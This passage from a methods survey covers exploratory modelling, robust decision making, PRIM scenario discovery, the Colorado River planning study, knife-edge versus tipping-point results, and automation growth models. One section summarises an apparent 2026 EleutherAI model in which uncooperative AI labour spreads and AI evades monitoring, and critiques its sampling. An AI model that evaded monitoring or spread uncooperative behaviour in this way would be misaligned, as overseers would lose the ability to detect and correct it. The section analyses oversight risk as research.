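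Dilution is a problem mainly for averages and shares. If a modeller claims that a collapse occurs in every defensible version, adding a hundred poor versions that also collapse doesn't strengthen the claim. But a single poor version without the collapse could wrongly refute it, so critics and defenders have to argue about whether that version is defensible. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method for several disciplines, treats judging whether options are defensible and equivalent as a separate step. The modeller can record a reason for each option before running anything, and publish the code so that critics can add or remove versions.

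## Searching for the conditions under which a conclusion fails

A grid of equations can show that a conclusion fails under some assumptions, but a government choosing a policy also needs to know which combinations of numbers and equations cause the failure. Researchers at RAND developed methods to find these combinations. They run a model thousands of times, pick out the runs in which a policy fails, and look for what those runs have in common.

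### Treating runs as experiments

The approach grew out of exploratory modelling, which Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, defined as using computational experiments to reason about systems with significant uncertainty. His RAND note *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) had already explained the reasons for it. Some very large models, such as digital wind tunnels, work well because engineers can check their predictions by experiment. Nobody can repeat a world war to check a model of combat, so a run of such a model shows only what follows from one set of assumptions and is not a forecast.

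Bankes thought many modellers ignored this difference. Because they could not check their predictions, they kept adding detail, which made their models look realistic but also made them harder to test. He recommended building several small models, each for a specific question. Sensitivity analysis, which modellers often treat as a spot check at the end, then becomes the main result.

Model runs can support an argument even if they aren't predictions. For example, they can show that a rule fails even under the assumptions most favourable to it. Consider the rule that people can keep their skills by doing 20% of tasks themselves. The model by Park and colleagues can't be used to reject it in this way, because a practice share of 9% is enough at the most favourable rates tested. Rejecting the rule therefore requires evidence about the actual rates.

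### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) turned exploratory modelling into a procedure for choosing policies under deep uncertainty. They use "deep uncertainty" for situations where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of different outcomes.

The analysts begin by listing the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the available policies, the possible relationships between them, and the measures of success. For delegation to AI, the uncertainties might include the rates of learning and forgetting and how often AI fails. One policy might require people to do a minimum share of tasks themselves. The relationships would include both published equations for forgetting. People who disagree about what matters can each have their own measure, such as human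 skill or economic output.

The computer then combines these into hundreds to millions of cases. The aim is to cover as many different plausible futures as possible, including unlikely ones, and then to search for futures in which a policy does badly. Lempert and colleagues usually measure this by regret, the difference between a policy's performance in a given future and that of the best available policy in the same future:

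Regret(policy, future) = best performance in that future − performance of the policy

The table gives invented scores for two policies in three futures, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI stays reliable | AI sometimes fails | AI becomes unavailable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice rule | 100 (0) | 90 (0) | 30 (35) | 35 |
| People must do 40% of tasks | 75 (25) | 70 (20) | 65 (0) | 25 |

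If all three futures are equally likely, having no rule gives the higher average score, 73 against 70. But its largest regret is 35, compared with 25 for the practice rule. The statistician Leonard Savage's rule of thumb is to pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the practice rule. Because a single very unlikely disaster can determine the choice under Savage's rule, Lempert and colleagues instead look for policies with small regret across a wide range of futures and measures.

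Neither policy in the table has small regret everywhere, so the next step is to revise them. A government could start without a rule and introduce one if AI failures become more common. If this adaptive policy scored 95, 85 and 60, its regret would be 5 in every future. The third score depends on the warning coming early enough. People in the model by Park and colleagues relearn very slowly once they have lost their skills, so a policy that introduced the rule too late could score much lower. The analysts therefore have to test the revised policy in the same way as the original ones.

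Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They found no robust fixed strategy and settled on an adaptive one called "Safety Valve". They then searched for the futures in which it performed worst.

A weakness of regret is that it depends on which policies are being compared. If someone added a policy that scored 95 when AI becomes unavailable, the regret of having no rule would rise from 35 to 65 in that future, even though its score would stay the same.

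### Finding the failures with PRIM

People can't see where a policy fails by reading through a database of thousands of futures, as they could with a table of three. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes scenario discovery, which uses algorithms to find sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes. Policymakers can then hedge against those conditions.

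Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper on scenario discovery used the patient rule induction method (PRIM). The documentation of the modelling toolkit TMIP-EMAT credits PRIM to Friedman and Fisher (1999). PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, makes the cut that most improves the share of failures inside the box, and repeats. It is "patient" because each slice is small, so one poor cut does little damage.

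Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. Cutting off the lowest 5% of forgetting rates removes 50 runs, none of which failed, so the share of failures rises from 20% to 21.1%. Cutting off the highest 5% of learning rates would remove 50 runs, four of which failed, and raise the share to only 20.6%. PRIM therefore makes the forgetting-rate cut. After about 33 cuts, each removing 5% of the remaining runs, the box holds about 180 runs.

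If 150 of those 180 runs are failures, two measures describe how good the box is:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box: 150/200 = 75%.
- Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures: 150/180 = 83%.

Of the other 820 runs, 50 fail, or about 6%. A smaller box with 100 runs and 95 failures would have a density of 95% but a coverage of only 47.5%, so the analyst has to choose between the two boxes. A box that restricts few inputs, such as "people forget quickly and AI often fails", is also easier to understand and monitor than a list of eight conditions. To find a second group of failures, the analyst can remove the runs in the first box and repeat the search.

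### When failures do not fit in a box

A box can only restrict each input separately, so it describes failures poorly when they depend on a ratio or other combination of inputs. For example, the 20% practice rule works only if people learn more than four times as fast as they forget, so the boundary between success and failure is a slanted line on a graph of the two rates.

Scenario discovery can look for successes as well as failures, but here no single box can have both full coverage and full density. The smallest box containing every success has forgetting rates below 0.025 and learning rates above 0.04, the limits already found by Monte Carlo filtering. Its coverage is 100%, but its density is only 50% if the sample is uniform. The largest box containing only successes has forgetting rates below 0.0175 and learning rates above 0.07, and it covers only half of the successes.

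The simplest remedy here is to add the ratio of the two rates as a new input. The condition that forgetting is less than a quarter as fast as learning then separates all the successes from all the failures. Finding the right combination is harder when nobody has solved the equations. Some decision trees can draw slanted boundaries automatically, but one of them, HHCART(D), did no better than PRIM when researchers compared the two.

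Another option is to use several boxes. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates PRIM and CART on Bryant and Lempert's original data. CART is a decision-tree method that splits the whole space into boxes. PRIM improves only density at each step, so *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) instead searches for boxes that offer different trade-offs between coverage, density and simplicity. It also discards boxes whose restrictions could easily be due to chance, which is a risk when an algorithm tries many cuts on a limited number of runs.

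None of these remedies helps if the analyst has defined failure badly. If a model can collapse in several ways, a single yes-or-no criterion combines them, and there may be no simple description that fits them all. The analyst can separate them by first grouping the runs by behaviour, as Rohr and Nardini did with their tumour model.

### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. A 1922 agreement and a later treaty with Mexico entitle users to 16.5 million acre-feet a year, or about 20 cubic kilometres. In 2010 seven US states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's large dams, began a study of whether the river could continue to meet demand until 2060. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a book chapter with two case studies, describes the study.

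The planners combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. They took some flows from historical records and evidence about the ancient climate, and others from climate models. One of their goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

Scenario discovery showed that current management was vulnerable in the lower part of the basin when a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year coincided with an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Both conditions had occurred in the historical record, so current management could fail even without an unprecedented change in the climate.

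The planners then tested four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In each, simulated managers checked the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and added the next measure when these fell below set values. In futures with declining supply, the two most effective portfolios cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Another portfolio, which favoured environmental measures, cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year but protected Lake Mead less well.

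The study affected how the planners worked and what they did. The Bureau of Reclamation first asked RAND to evaluate the method, then adopted it for the study's analysis of vulnerabilities and responses. Afterwards the basin's managers began to develop the measures with the least regret. A follow-up by Bloom in 2015 compared adaptive strategies with fixed ones. Keeping current management had high regret in dry futures, and taking every measure at once had high regret in wet ones. The adaptive strategies were more balanced, but none was best in every future. In many plausible futures, none of the measures would be enough.

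### The objection that ranges are hidden probabilities

Analysts often use these methods to avoid assigning probabilities, but every sample has some distribution. If a policy fails in 20% of sampled futures, readers will probably take this as a 20% chance of failure. But if the analyst widens one range so that only half of the runs fall within the old limits, and the policy never fails outside them, the failure rate drops to about 10%.

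The box is less sensitive to this change. It now holds about 90 runs, of which 75 fail, so its coverage and density are still 75% and 83%. They would change if the wider range contained new failures or if the analyst sampled some parts of the box more heavily than others. Even so, a statement about the conditions under which a policy fails usually depends less on the ranges than a statement about how often it fails.

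Lempert and colleagues suggest introducing probabilities late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and asking how different those probabilities would have to be to change the decision. In the table above, if the first two futures are equally likely, the practice rule has the higher average score once the chance that AI becomes unavailable exceeds about 39%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 39%. In a similar analysis of the Colorado, Bloom found that the study's measures would probably be insufficient if the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%. The basin would then need more drastic changes, such as new pricing or water markets.

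This reply doesn't remove the need for judgement, because the ranges still determine which futures the analysts consider. Lempert and colleagues recommend including doubtful futures, since leaving out an important one is worse than including an impossible one. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) reports that the severity and length of the Colorado drought were unexpected, which supports this advice. If a doubtful future turns out to be decisive, the analysts can examine it more closely and remove it if it is implausible. They should publish their reasons, because otherwise they could remove the futures in which their preferred policy fails.

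### EleutherAI's model of control over AI

In 2026 the AI research group EleutherAI published a model of whether people can keep control as AI does more of the work of building new AI. It divides this work into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to make them uncooperative too. People and cooperative AI also produce some uncooperative work by accident, which is called leakage. They build monitoring to find and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI develops ways to evade the monitoring.

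EleutherAI drew random values for seven parameters and discarded combinations in which the share of misbehaviour that monitoring detects would currently be changing by more than 10 percentage points a year.

| Sampled parameter | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.006–0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22–0.95 in the rest | 0.062 |
| Leakage from people | 0.045–0.085 | 0.062 |
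| Self-propagation of uncooperative work, relative to cooperative work | 0.85–1.35 | 1 |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 0.73–5.48 | 2 |
| Share of misbehaviour detected today | 30–90% | 50% |
| Share detected in the long run | 5–95% | 50% |
| AI's productivity at monitoring, relative to people's | 0.33–3 | 1 |

With the central values, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, and 35% of the sampled worlds stay below that threshold. EleutherAI reports that leakage and self-propagation matter more than the advantage of evasion. Current misbehaviour mostly can't spread without human help. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explainer, calls the effect of that changing "the single most important thing to understand".

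The 35% figure is an example of a hidden probability. With everything else at its central value, leakage from AI has to be below about 0.03 to keep the uncooperative share under 10%. EleutherAI sampled leakage so that every doubling within a range was equally likely, which puts about 37% of draws below 0.03. If it had made every value in the lower range equally likely, only about 9% would be below 0.03. The other parameters also affect the outcome, but far fewer worlds would probably end well under that sampling.

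Reducing self-propagation below 0.7 would also rescue the central path on its own, as would reducing the evasion advantage below 0.7. Both values lie outside the sampled ranges. EleutherAI's maps of outcomes vary only one or two parameters at a time, but running PRIM on the sampled worlds could reveal failures that depend on three or more.

Structural assumptions matter at least as much. The model treats all of today's misbehaviour as able to spread itself, because EleutherAI expects such misbehaviour to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour can spread itself, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5% instead of 25%. On the other hand, letting leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time, with occasional large jumps, lowers the share of worlds that stay below 10% from 35% to 20–25%.

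EleutherAI also tested a possible warning sign for an adaptive policy, which is observed misbehaviour above today's level when AI contributes as much as people to building new AI. Of the sampled worlds where observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level at that point, 60% end well, compared with 29% of those where it is above. But for every good path, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. A rise in observed misbehaviour could therefore justify stricter oversight, but a low level would not be enough to justify relaxing it.

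## Telling knife-edge results from real tipping points

A search for failures often finds a boundary between acceptable outcomes and collapse. Sometimes the collapse happens only because the modeller set some quantity to exactly zero, and it disappears once that quantity is slightly positive. In other models the boundary is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which feedback carries the system to a different lasting state. Small changes to the equations usually move such a threshold but don't remove it. The code alone can also produce a jump, for example through rounding errors or the order in which simulated people act. A graph of outcomes may not be enough to tell these cases apart.

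### Structural stability and bifurcation

A marble in a bowl rests at the bottom. Tilting the bowl slightly moves the resting place, but there is still only one, and the marble still rolls back to it after a nudge. On a perfectly level table, a marble can rest anywhere, but the slightest tilt makes it roll off. Mathematicians call a model structurally stable if it behaves like the bowl, keeping the same number and kinds of equilibria after any sufficiently small change to its equations.

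The stability of an equilibrium concerns small changes to the system's state, while structural stability concerns small changes to the model itself. A model can contain an unstable equilibrium and still be structurally stable. For example, a marble balanced on a ridge between two hollows rolls away if nudged, but slightly reshaping the ground moves the ridge without removing it.

A bifurcation is a parameter value at which the number or stability of the equilibria changes. Suppose a marble lies in one of two hollows and the floor beneath it slowly rises. At some height the hollow disappears and the marble rolls into the other one. Lowering the floor again restores the hollow but doesn't bring the marble back. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. If the ground had a slightly different shape, the hollow would still disappear, but at a slightly different height.

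### Sixty years of argument about growth

The term "knife-edge" comes from Solow's criticism of Roy Harrod's 1939 theory of unstable growth. Harrod's "warranted" growth rate is the saving rate divided by the extra capital needed for each extra unit of output. In the earlier example of an economy that saves 6% of its income, this rate is 2%. If sales grow faster than that, firms run short of capital and order more machines, which pushes growth up further. If sales grow more slowly, firms cut their orders and growth falls further.

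Solow thought that history did not fit these models. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), he said they would lead a visitor from Mars to expect that capitalism had destroyed itself long ago. In one standard version of his own model, where firms can substitute capital for labour, the ratio of capital to output settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate of the labour force. If the labour force grows by 2% a year, an economy that saves 5.9% of its output settles at a ratio of 2.95, one that saves 6.1% settles at 3.05, and both can then grow steadily.

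Whether this answered Harrod is disputed. Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, argue that Harrod wanted to explain medium-run fluctuations, not long-run growth, and never assumed fixed proportions of capital and labour. Solow's model assumes full employment and that firms invest whatever people save, so the feedback between sales and orders can't occur in it. Solow said in the lecture that he had dealt with only one of two kinds of instability. His model showed that steady growth is possible at many saving rates, but not that an economy pushed off its path would return to it. Harrod also disliked the "knife-edge" label. HET Website's *The Harrod-Domar Model* quotes his 1970 reply to a critic: "I hope that we shall hear no more of the 'Harrod knife-edge.'"

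Solow's model also has a knife-edge of its own, because its steady growth requires the labour force to grow exponentially. In 2007 the economist Jakub Growiec argued that every model of steady exponential growth needs some condition of this kind. The simplest example is

dX/dt = αX^φ

where X could be technology, capital or population. Growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is any larger, X becomes infinite in a finite time, and if φ is any smaller, the growth rate falls towards zero. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extended the result to any sufficiently smooth growth pattern that the modeller fixes in advance. Replacing exponential growth with another curve therefore only replaces one exact condition with another.

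Whether φ is exactly 1 matters less for some claims than for others. Suppose X starts at 1 and α is 0.02, so growth begins at 2% a year. After a century, X is 7.24 if φ is 0.99, 7.39 if φ is 1, and 7.54 if φ is 1.01. After 5,000 years, the growth rate has halved if φ is 0.99, and X has become infinite if φ is 1.01. As Growiec points out, no data could rule out a sufficiently small deviation from 1. An economist can use the exponential model to forecast a few decades ahead, but not to show that growth can continue forever. Growiec accepts that some knife-edge assumptions may be approximately right, and Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) had already argued that growth theories based on innovation don't depend on their exact assumptions as much as they seem to.

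### When any advantage leads to total replacement

A simple model of competition between people and AI has the same weakness. Let x be the share of some activity that AI runs, and let s be its advantage over people:

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

If AI's advantage, s, is above zero, AI eventually runs everything. Whether s is 0.5 or 0.0001 affects only how long that takes. If s is even slightly below zero, AI disappears, and if s is exactly zero, AI's share stays where it started.

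The equation ignores people who switch for reasons that have nothing to do with this advantage. A new manager may prefer human staff, for example, or a firm may adopt AI because a competitor did. Suppose that organisations switch in each direction at the same rate, μ. AI gains μ(1 − x) and loses μx, a net change of μ(1 − 2x), so the equation becomes

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x)

Setting this to zero gives the share at which AI settles:

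x = [s − 2μ + √(s² + 4μ²)]/(2s)

| AI's advantage | Share AI ends up running |
|---|---|
| s = μ/10 | 51% |
| s = μ | 62% |
| s = 10μ | 91% |
| s = 100μ | 99% |

Total replacement now never happens, however small the turnover. The claim that even a tiny advantage is decisive also fails, because an advantage one tenth the turnover rate leaves AI with barely more than half of the activity. But a large advantage still leads to nearly total replacement. A modeller could defend the narrower claim that AI ends up running at least 90% of the activity if its advantage is more than about 8.9 times the turnover rate. Researchers can test that claim because it depends on two quantities they can measure and compare.

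The last 1% makes little difference to a forecast of employment, but it could matter a great deal to a claim that the loss is permanent, because people who still run a few organisations might be able to teach others.

The result also depends on which neglected term the modeller adds. If turnover moves organisations only from people to AI, total replacement still occurs. If it moves them only from AI to people, AI's share settles at 1 − μ/s, which is 90% when s = 10μ and zero when s = μ. The modeller therefore has to explain why a term is realistic instead of choosing one because it preserves or overturns the conclusion.

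### A threshold that survives turnover

Now suppose that AI has an advantage only where it is already common, perhaps because suppliers, training and regulations adapt to whatever most organisations use:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.5)

If AI starts with less than half of the activity, it disappears, and if it starts with more, it takes over completely. Adding the same turnover term, μ(1 − 2x), gives an equation that factors neatly:

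dx/dt = (1 − 2x)[μ − x(1 − x)/2]

The middle equilibrium stays at 50%. The other two are at x = [1 ± √(1 − 8μ)]/2 and are stable for every μ below 0.125. AI's share settles at 11% or 89% when μ is 0.05, and at 28% or 72% when μ is 0.1. The two states merge at 50% when μ reaches 0.125. The existence of two lasting states is therefore robust to small values of μ, although the "all or nothing" outcome is again a knife-edge result because it requires μ to be exactly zero.

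The threshold stays at exactly 50% only because the equation treats people and AI symmetrically. Replacing x − 0.5 with x − 0.5 + a breaks the symmetry by giving AI an extra advantage a. With μ at 0.05 and a at 0.1, the threshold moves to 31%. The table shows where AI's share settles for different values of a.

| Extra advantage of AI (a) | Starting with almost no AI | Starting with almost only AI |
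|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 8% | 8% |
| −0.10 | 9% | 82% |
| 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 92% |

In the middle three rows, the outcome depends on the starting point. If AI starts out rare and its advantage a slowly increases, its share rises gradually to about 23%. Once a passes about 0.118, the low state disappears and the share jumps to 91%. Returning a to zero lowers the share only to 89%. AI's share would collapse only if people gained an advantage of more than 0.118 over it.

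### How to test a threshold

**One test is to add small terms that the model left out**, such as turnover, immigration, mistakes or slow relearning. For example, Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation has two stable outcomes, in which learners delegate either nothing or everything. The figures below are original calculations from their equations, with their default settings and an AI skill of 0.5. Both outcomes remain stable after adding turnover of 0.05 to the delegation equation. Skilled learners settle at a skill of 0.88 and delegate 7% of tasks, while unskilled learners settle at 0.01 and delegate 98%. The unstable point between them moves from 33% delegation to 31%.

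The two outcomes are therefore not a knife-edge result, but the skilled outcome is less robust and disappears once turnover exceeds about 0.11. At a turnover of 0.15, all learners end with skill below 0.04 and delegate 93% of tasks, wherever they start. Random switching hurts skilled learners more because it makes them delegate, which erodes the skill that had kept them from delegating.

The modeller raises the parameter slowly from a low value, lets the model settle at each step, and then lowers it again. If the jumps up and down occur at different values, the model has hysteresis. A model that merely responds slowly can trace a similar loop. The modeller can tell the two apart by repeating the test at half the speed, which shrinks a loop caused by delay but leaves true hysteresis in place.

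**One test is to vary the noise and the population size.** Random events can push a group over a threshold long before its original state disappears. In many models with two stable states, the average time before this happens grows roughly exponentially with population size. If a group of 100 simulated people crosses after 1,000 steps on average, a group of 200 might take about a million steps. Park and colleagues attribute their threshold at K = 0.85 to such fluctuations, so this test is especially important for their result. A jump that moves or vanishes when the program takes shorter time steps probably comes from the code.

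**A steep rise in adoption isn't enough to show feedback.** A fall in price could persuade many organisations to adopt AI at once without any of them influencing the others. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, gives a stricter condition: one unit of change must cause at least one further unit. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI and lead 60 others to adopt it, and those 60 lead 36 more. At that rate, adoption stops at about 250 firms. If the first 100 led 110 others to adopt it, adoption would keep growing until something else limited it. Researchers could estimate how many further adoptions each one causes by giving AI tools to randomly chosen offices and counting how many of their partners follow.

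### An experiment on committed minorities

The best-known direct test of a social threshold is *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which used a naming game. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players in random pairs saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was, but every group soon settled on one name.

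The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players switched. Where the minority was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them did. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

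The result matched a model in which people remember their most recent encounters and choose the name most likely to earn them money. Suppose players remember 12 encounters and switch to a new name if more than half of those encounters involved it. A player has about a 1.4% chance of switching if 25% of their partners use the new name, and about a 0.07% chance if 15% do. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, so these rare switches can start a cascade.

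Centola and colleagues say explicitly that they don't expect 25% to be universal. In the same model, they found that the predicted threshold is lower if people remember fewer than five encounters, and rises with longer memories while staying well below 50%. In very large populations with a memory of 12 encounters, it approaches 24.3%. Earlier theoretical work had predicted a threshold of 10%, and studies of women in organisations had suggested 30% or 40%. The experimental results contradict the 10% figure for this game and are broadly consistent with 30%.

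Centola and colleagues set the size of the minority themselves, so no outside event could have caused both a larger minority and the switch. They also let everyone in a group meet everyone else, which removed differences in social networks. But they tested only ten groups, none with a minority between 21% and 25%. The model fit the results closely, but this is less impressive because the researchers estimated the players' memory from the same ten groups. The players also had no attachment to a name beyond the money it earned them. When the researchers extended the model to people biased towards the old convention, the threshold rose only slightly, but they did not test this on real groups.

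Later experiments studied more consequential norms. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) examined when groups under pressure to conform replace one norm with another. They note that a lack of experimental data had made it hard to choose between competing models of such thresholds. Their work tests the broader theory rather than repeating the naming game, so it can't confirm the 25% figure.

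### Early-warning signals and false alarms

If some thresholds are real, it would help to detect them before crossing them. The most common method is to look for critical slowing down. As a stable state approaches the point where it disappears, the forces that restore it weaken, so the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Its fluctuations also tend to grow, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely.

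In the model with two lasting states, recovery slows as the jump approaches. With μ at 0.05 and no extra advantage for AI, a small disturbance to the low state takes 2.3 units of time to shrink by half. It takes 6.8 units when the extra advantage is 0.10 and about 19 when it is 0.115, just before the jump. An observer who measured recovery times would have some warning, even though AI's share had risen only from 11% to 21%.

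Recovery can also slow down when no tipping point exists. The replacement model with turnover has only one stable state, and AI's share changes smoothly with its advantage. Yet if the advantage falls from 10μ to zero, recovery from a disturbance becomes about five times slower. A monitor based only on slower recovery would raise a false alarm.

False alarms are a serious problem when real tipping points are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 institutions are close to one, and a test detects 80% of these but gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. It would flag 16 institutions correctly and 98 incorrectly, so only 14% of the alarms would be real. These rates are invented, and nobody has records of enough collapses of social institutions to estimate real ones.

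The warning signals can also fail to appear. Abrams and colleagues explain that critical slowing down doesn't precede transitions caused by random shocks or by conditions changing too fast for the system to keep up. They add that studies of real systems have found narrow windows for detection and difficulty in separating warnings from noise. Machine-learning methods have shown promise on past climate shifts and collapses of animal populations, but Abrams and colleagues recommend combining several methods with knowledge of the mechanism. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a society is safe, especially if AI is improving quickly.

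### Do researchers claim too many social tipping points?

In 2023 the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit argued that researchers had begun to claim social tipping points too freely. Hodbod, Milkoreit and colleagues wrote in *Principles for a Case Study Approach to Social Tipping Points* that there was broad evidence for tipping points in ecosystems and the climate, but that the literature did not yet contain convincing case studies of social ones. They attributed this mainly to research methods and proposed looking for multiple stable states, self-reinforcing feedback, abruptness and limited reversibility.

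A laboratory experiment can't settle this dispute, because it can show that a threshold occurs under controlled conditions but not that one caused a particular historical change. The naming game provides good evidence of abruptness and feedback. Its evidence on reversibility is weaker, because Centola and colleagues did not report withdrawing the minority to see whether the new name lasted.

Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, accept that people have used the term "tipping point" too loosely, but would restrict it rather than abandon it. They require self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence, and call changes that lack any of these other kinds of transition. The spread of smartphones does not qualify because they find no sharp threshold, although it was hard to reverse and involved feedback, since phones became more useful as more people had them.

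They also answer the objection that researchers keep announcing different thresholds for the same system. The threshold is a surface across several variables, so any single number applies only under particular conditions. One such number is the 40% deforestation often cited as the point at which the Amazon rainforest will die back. Depending on temperature, rainfall and fire, the forest might survive a loss of 50% or collapse after a loss of 20%. Similarly, high petrol prices could set off rapid adoption of electric cars even with few charging stations.

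This answer is convincing as mathematics, and the threshold above, which moved from 50% to 31%, is a small example. But it makes claims about tipping points harder to refute. If a predicted collapse doesn't happen, a defender can always say that some other variable moved the threshold. To prevent this, researchers have to state in advance which variables matter, roughly how far each would move the threshold, and what observation would show that there is no threshold.

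## Where a model ends up and how fast it gets there

A modeller can show that a threshold is real, and that society ends up in a bad state beyond it, without learning whether this would take twenty years or a thousand. The date also depends on how fast the model's variables change and what values they start from.

In the simple model of competition between people and AI, dx/dt = s·x(1 − x), AI's share x approaches 100% for any positive advantage s, provided nobody switches for other reasons. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to go from a share x₀ to a share x₁:

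t = (1/s) × [ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀))]

For a rise from 1% to 99%, the part in brackets is 2 × ln 99, or 9.19, so the transition takes 18 years if s is 0.5 per year and 184 years if s is 0.05. If AI ran 1% of the activity in 2026, it would run practically all of it by 2100 at the faster rate, but only 29% at the slower one.

If the starting share is 0.1% instead of 1%, the slow transition takes another 46 years. When the advantage changes over time, a transition starting from 1% is complete once the yearly advantages add up to 9.19. If s starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each year, this takes about 43 years.

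### When speed decides the outcome

In that equation, s changes how soon the model reaches its final state but not what that state is. Economists have studied models of automation in which the speed also determines where the economy ends up.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones divide production into many tasks. Machines do a share m of them, using one unit of capital for each unit of the task, and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits the whole economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½, total output is

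Y = A / [m²/K + (1 − m)²/L]

where K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. In a competitive economy, income then divides as follows:

capital's income / labour's income = [m/(1 − m)]² × L/K

Automation and capital accumulation push this ratio in opposite directions. Automation raises m, which favours the owners of capital. Accumulation raises K, which makes the output of machines cheap and the remaining human tasks relatively expensive. A rise in m from 90% to 99% increases the squared term 121-fold, but labour keeps the same share of income if capital per worker also grows 121-fold.

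Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, but labour's share of income settles at around two-thirds. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in 1967, in which slow-growing sectors take up a growing share of an economy because their products become relatively expensive.

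The same equations determine how fast automation would have to be to overturn this result. The table shows original calculations for an economy that saves 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and has A equal to 1. Machines eventually do virtually every task in all five rows.

| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth of output | Labour's long-run share of income | Long-run wages |
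|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 65% | Rise 2% a year |
| 2.5% | 5% | 50% | Rise 5% a year |
| 5% | 10% | 25% | Rise 10% a year |
| 10% | 15% | 0 | Rise 10% a year |
| 20% | 15% | 0 | Fall to what a machine earns |

If machines did everything, capital could grow by 20% − 5% = 15% a year. The outcome depends on how fast the tasks left to people shrink compared with that rate. Labour keeps a positive share of income if they shrink by less than 7.5% a year, half that rate. Between 7.5% and 15%, labour's share falls to zero but wages still rise. Above 15%, people run out of tasks faster than the economy can build machines, so they end up competing with machines for the same work. In March 2026, Bond and Kremens reported a result of this kind, that labour's share stays above zero when automation is slow relative to capital accumulation, even if automation reaches every task in the limit.

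These thresholds depend on who saves. Suppose people save 40% of their wages and none of their capital income. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy has two possible long-run outcomes. Once machines do nearly everything, labour's share of income climbs to 77% if it starts above about 23%. If it starts lower, wages are too small a part of income to pay for new machines, growth stops, and people eventually earn no more than a machine does. If machines take over more than 2.5% of the remaining tasks each year, only the outcome without growth is possible.

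The elasticity also matters. Aghion and colleagues begin with an older model by Joseph Zeira in which it is exactly 1. Capital's share of income then equals the combined weight of the automated tasks in production, so labour's share goes to zero as automation nears completion, however slowly that happens. Aghion and colleagues set the pace of automation from outside the model because, as they acknowledge, economists don't know enough to say how quickly firms would choose to automate.

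### Full automation and almost full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can do every task below a frontier that moves up the ranking exponentially.

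If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the automation frontier eventually passes it and all tasks are automated. Wages then collapse to what a machine earns, no matter how much people save. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain unautomated. Wages can then rise forever if enough complex tasks remain, but they eventually collapse if too few do.

An economy with 99% automation can therefore differ greatly from one with 100%. With an elasticity of ½ and unlimited capital, the paper's formula implies that workers who do the last 1% of tasks earn 10,000 times what they would earn under full automation. Real economies have limited capital, and when the amount is fixed, wages fall before automation is complete. In one example, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are strong complements, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

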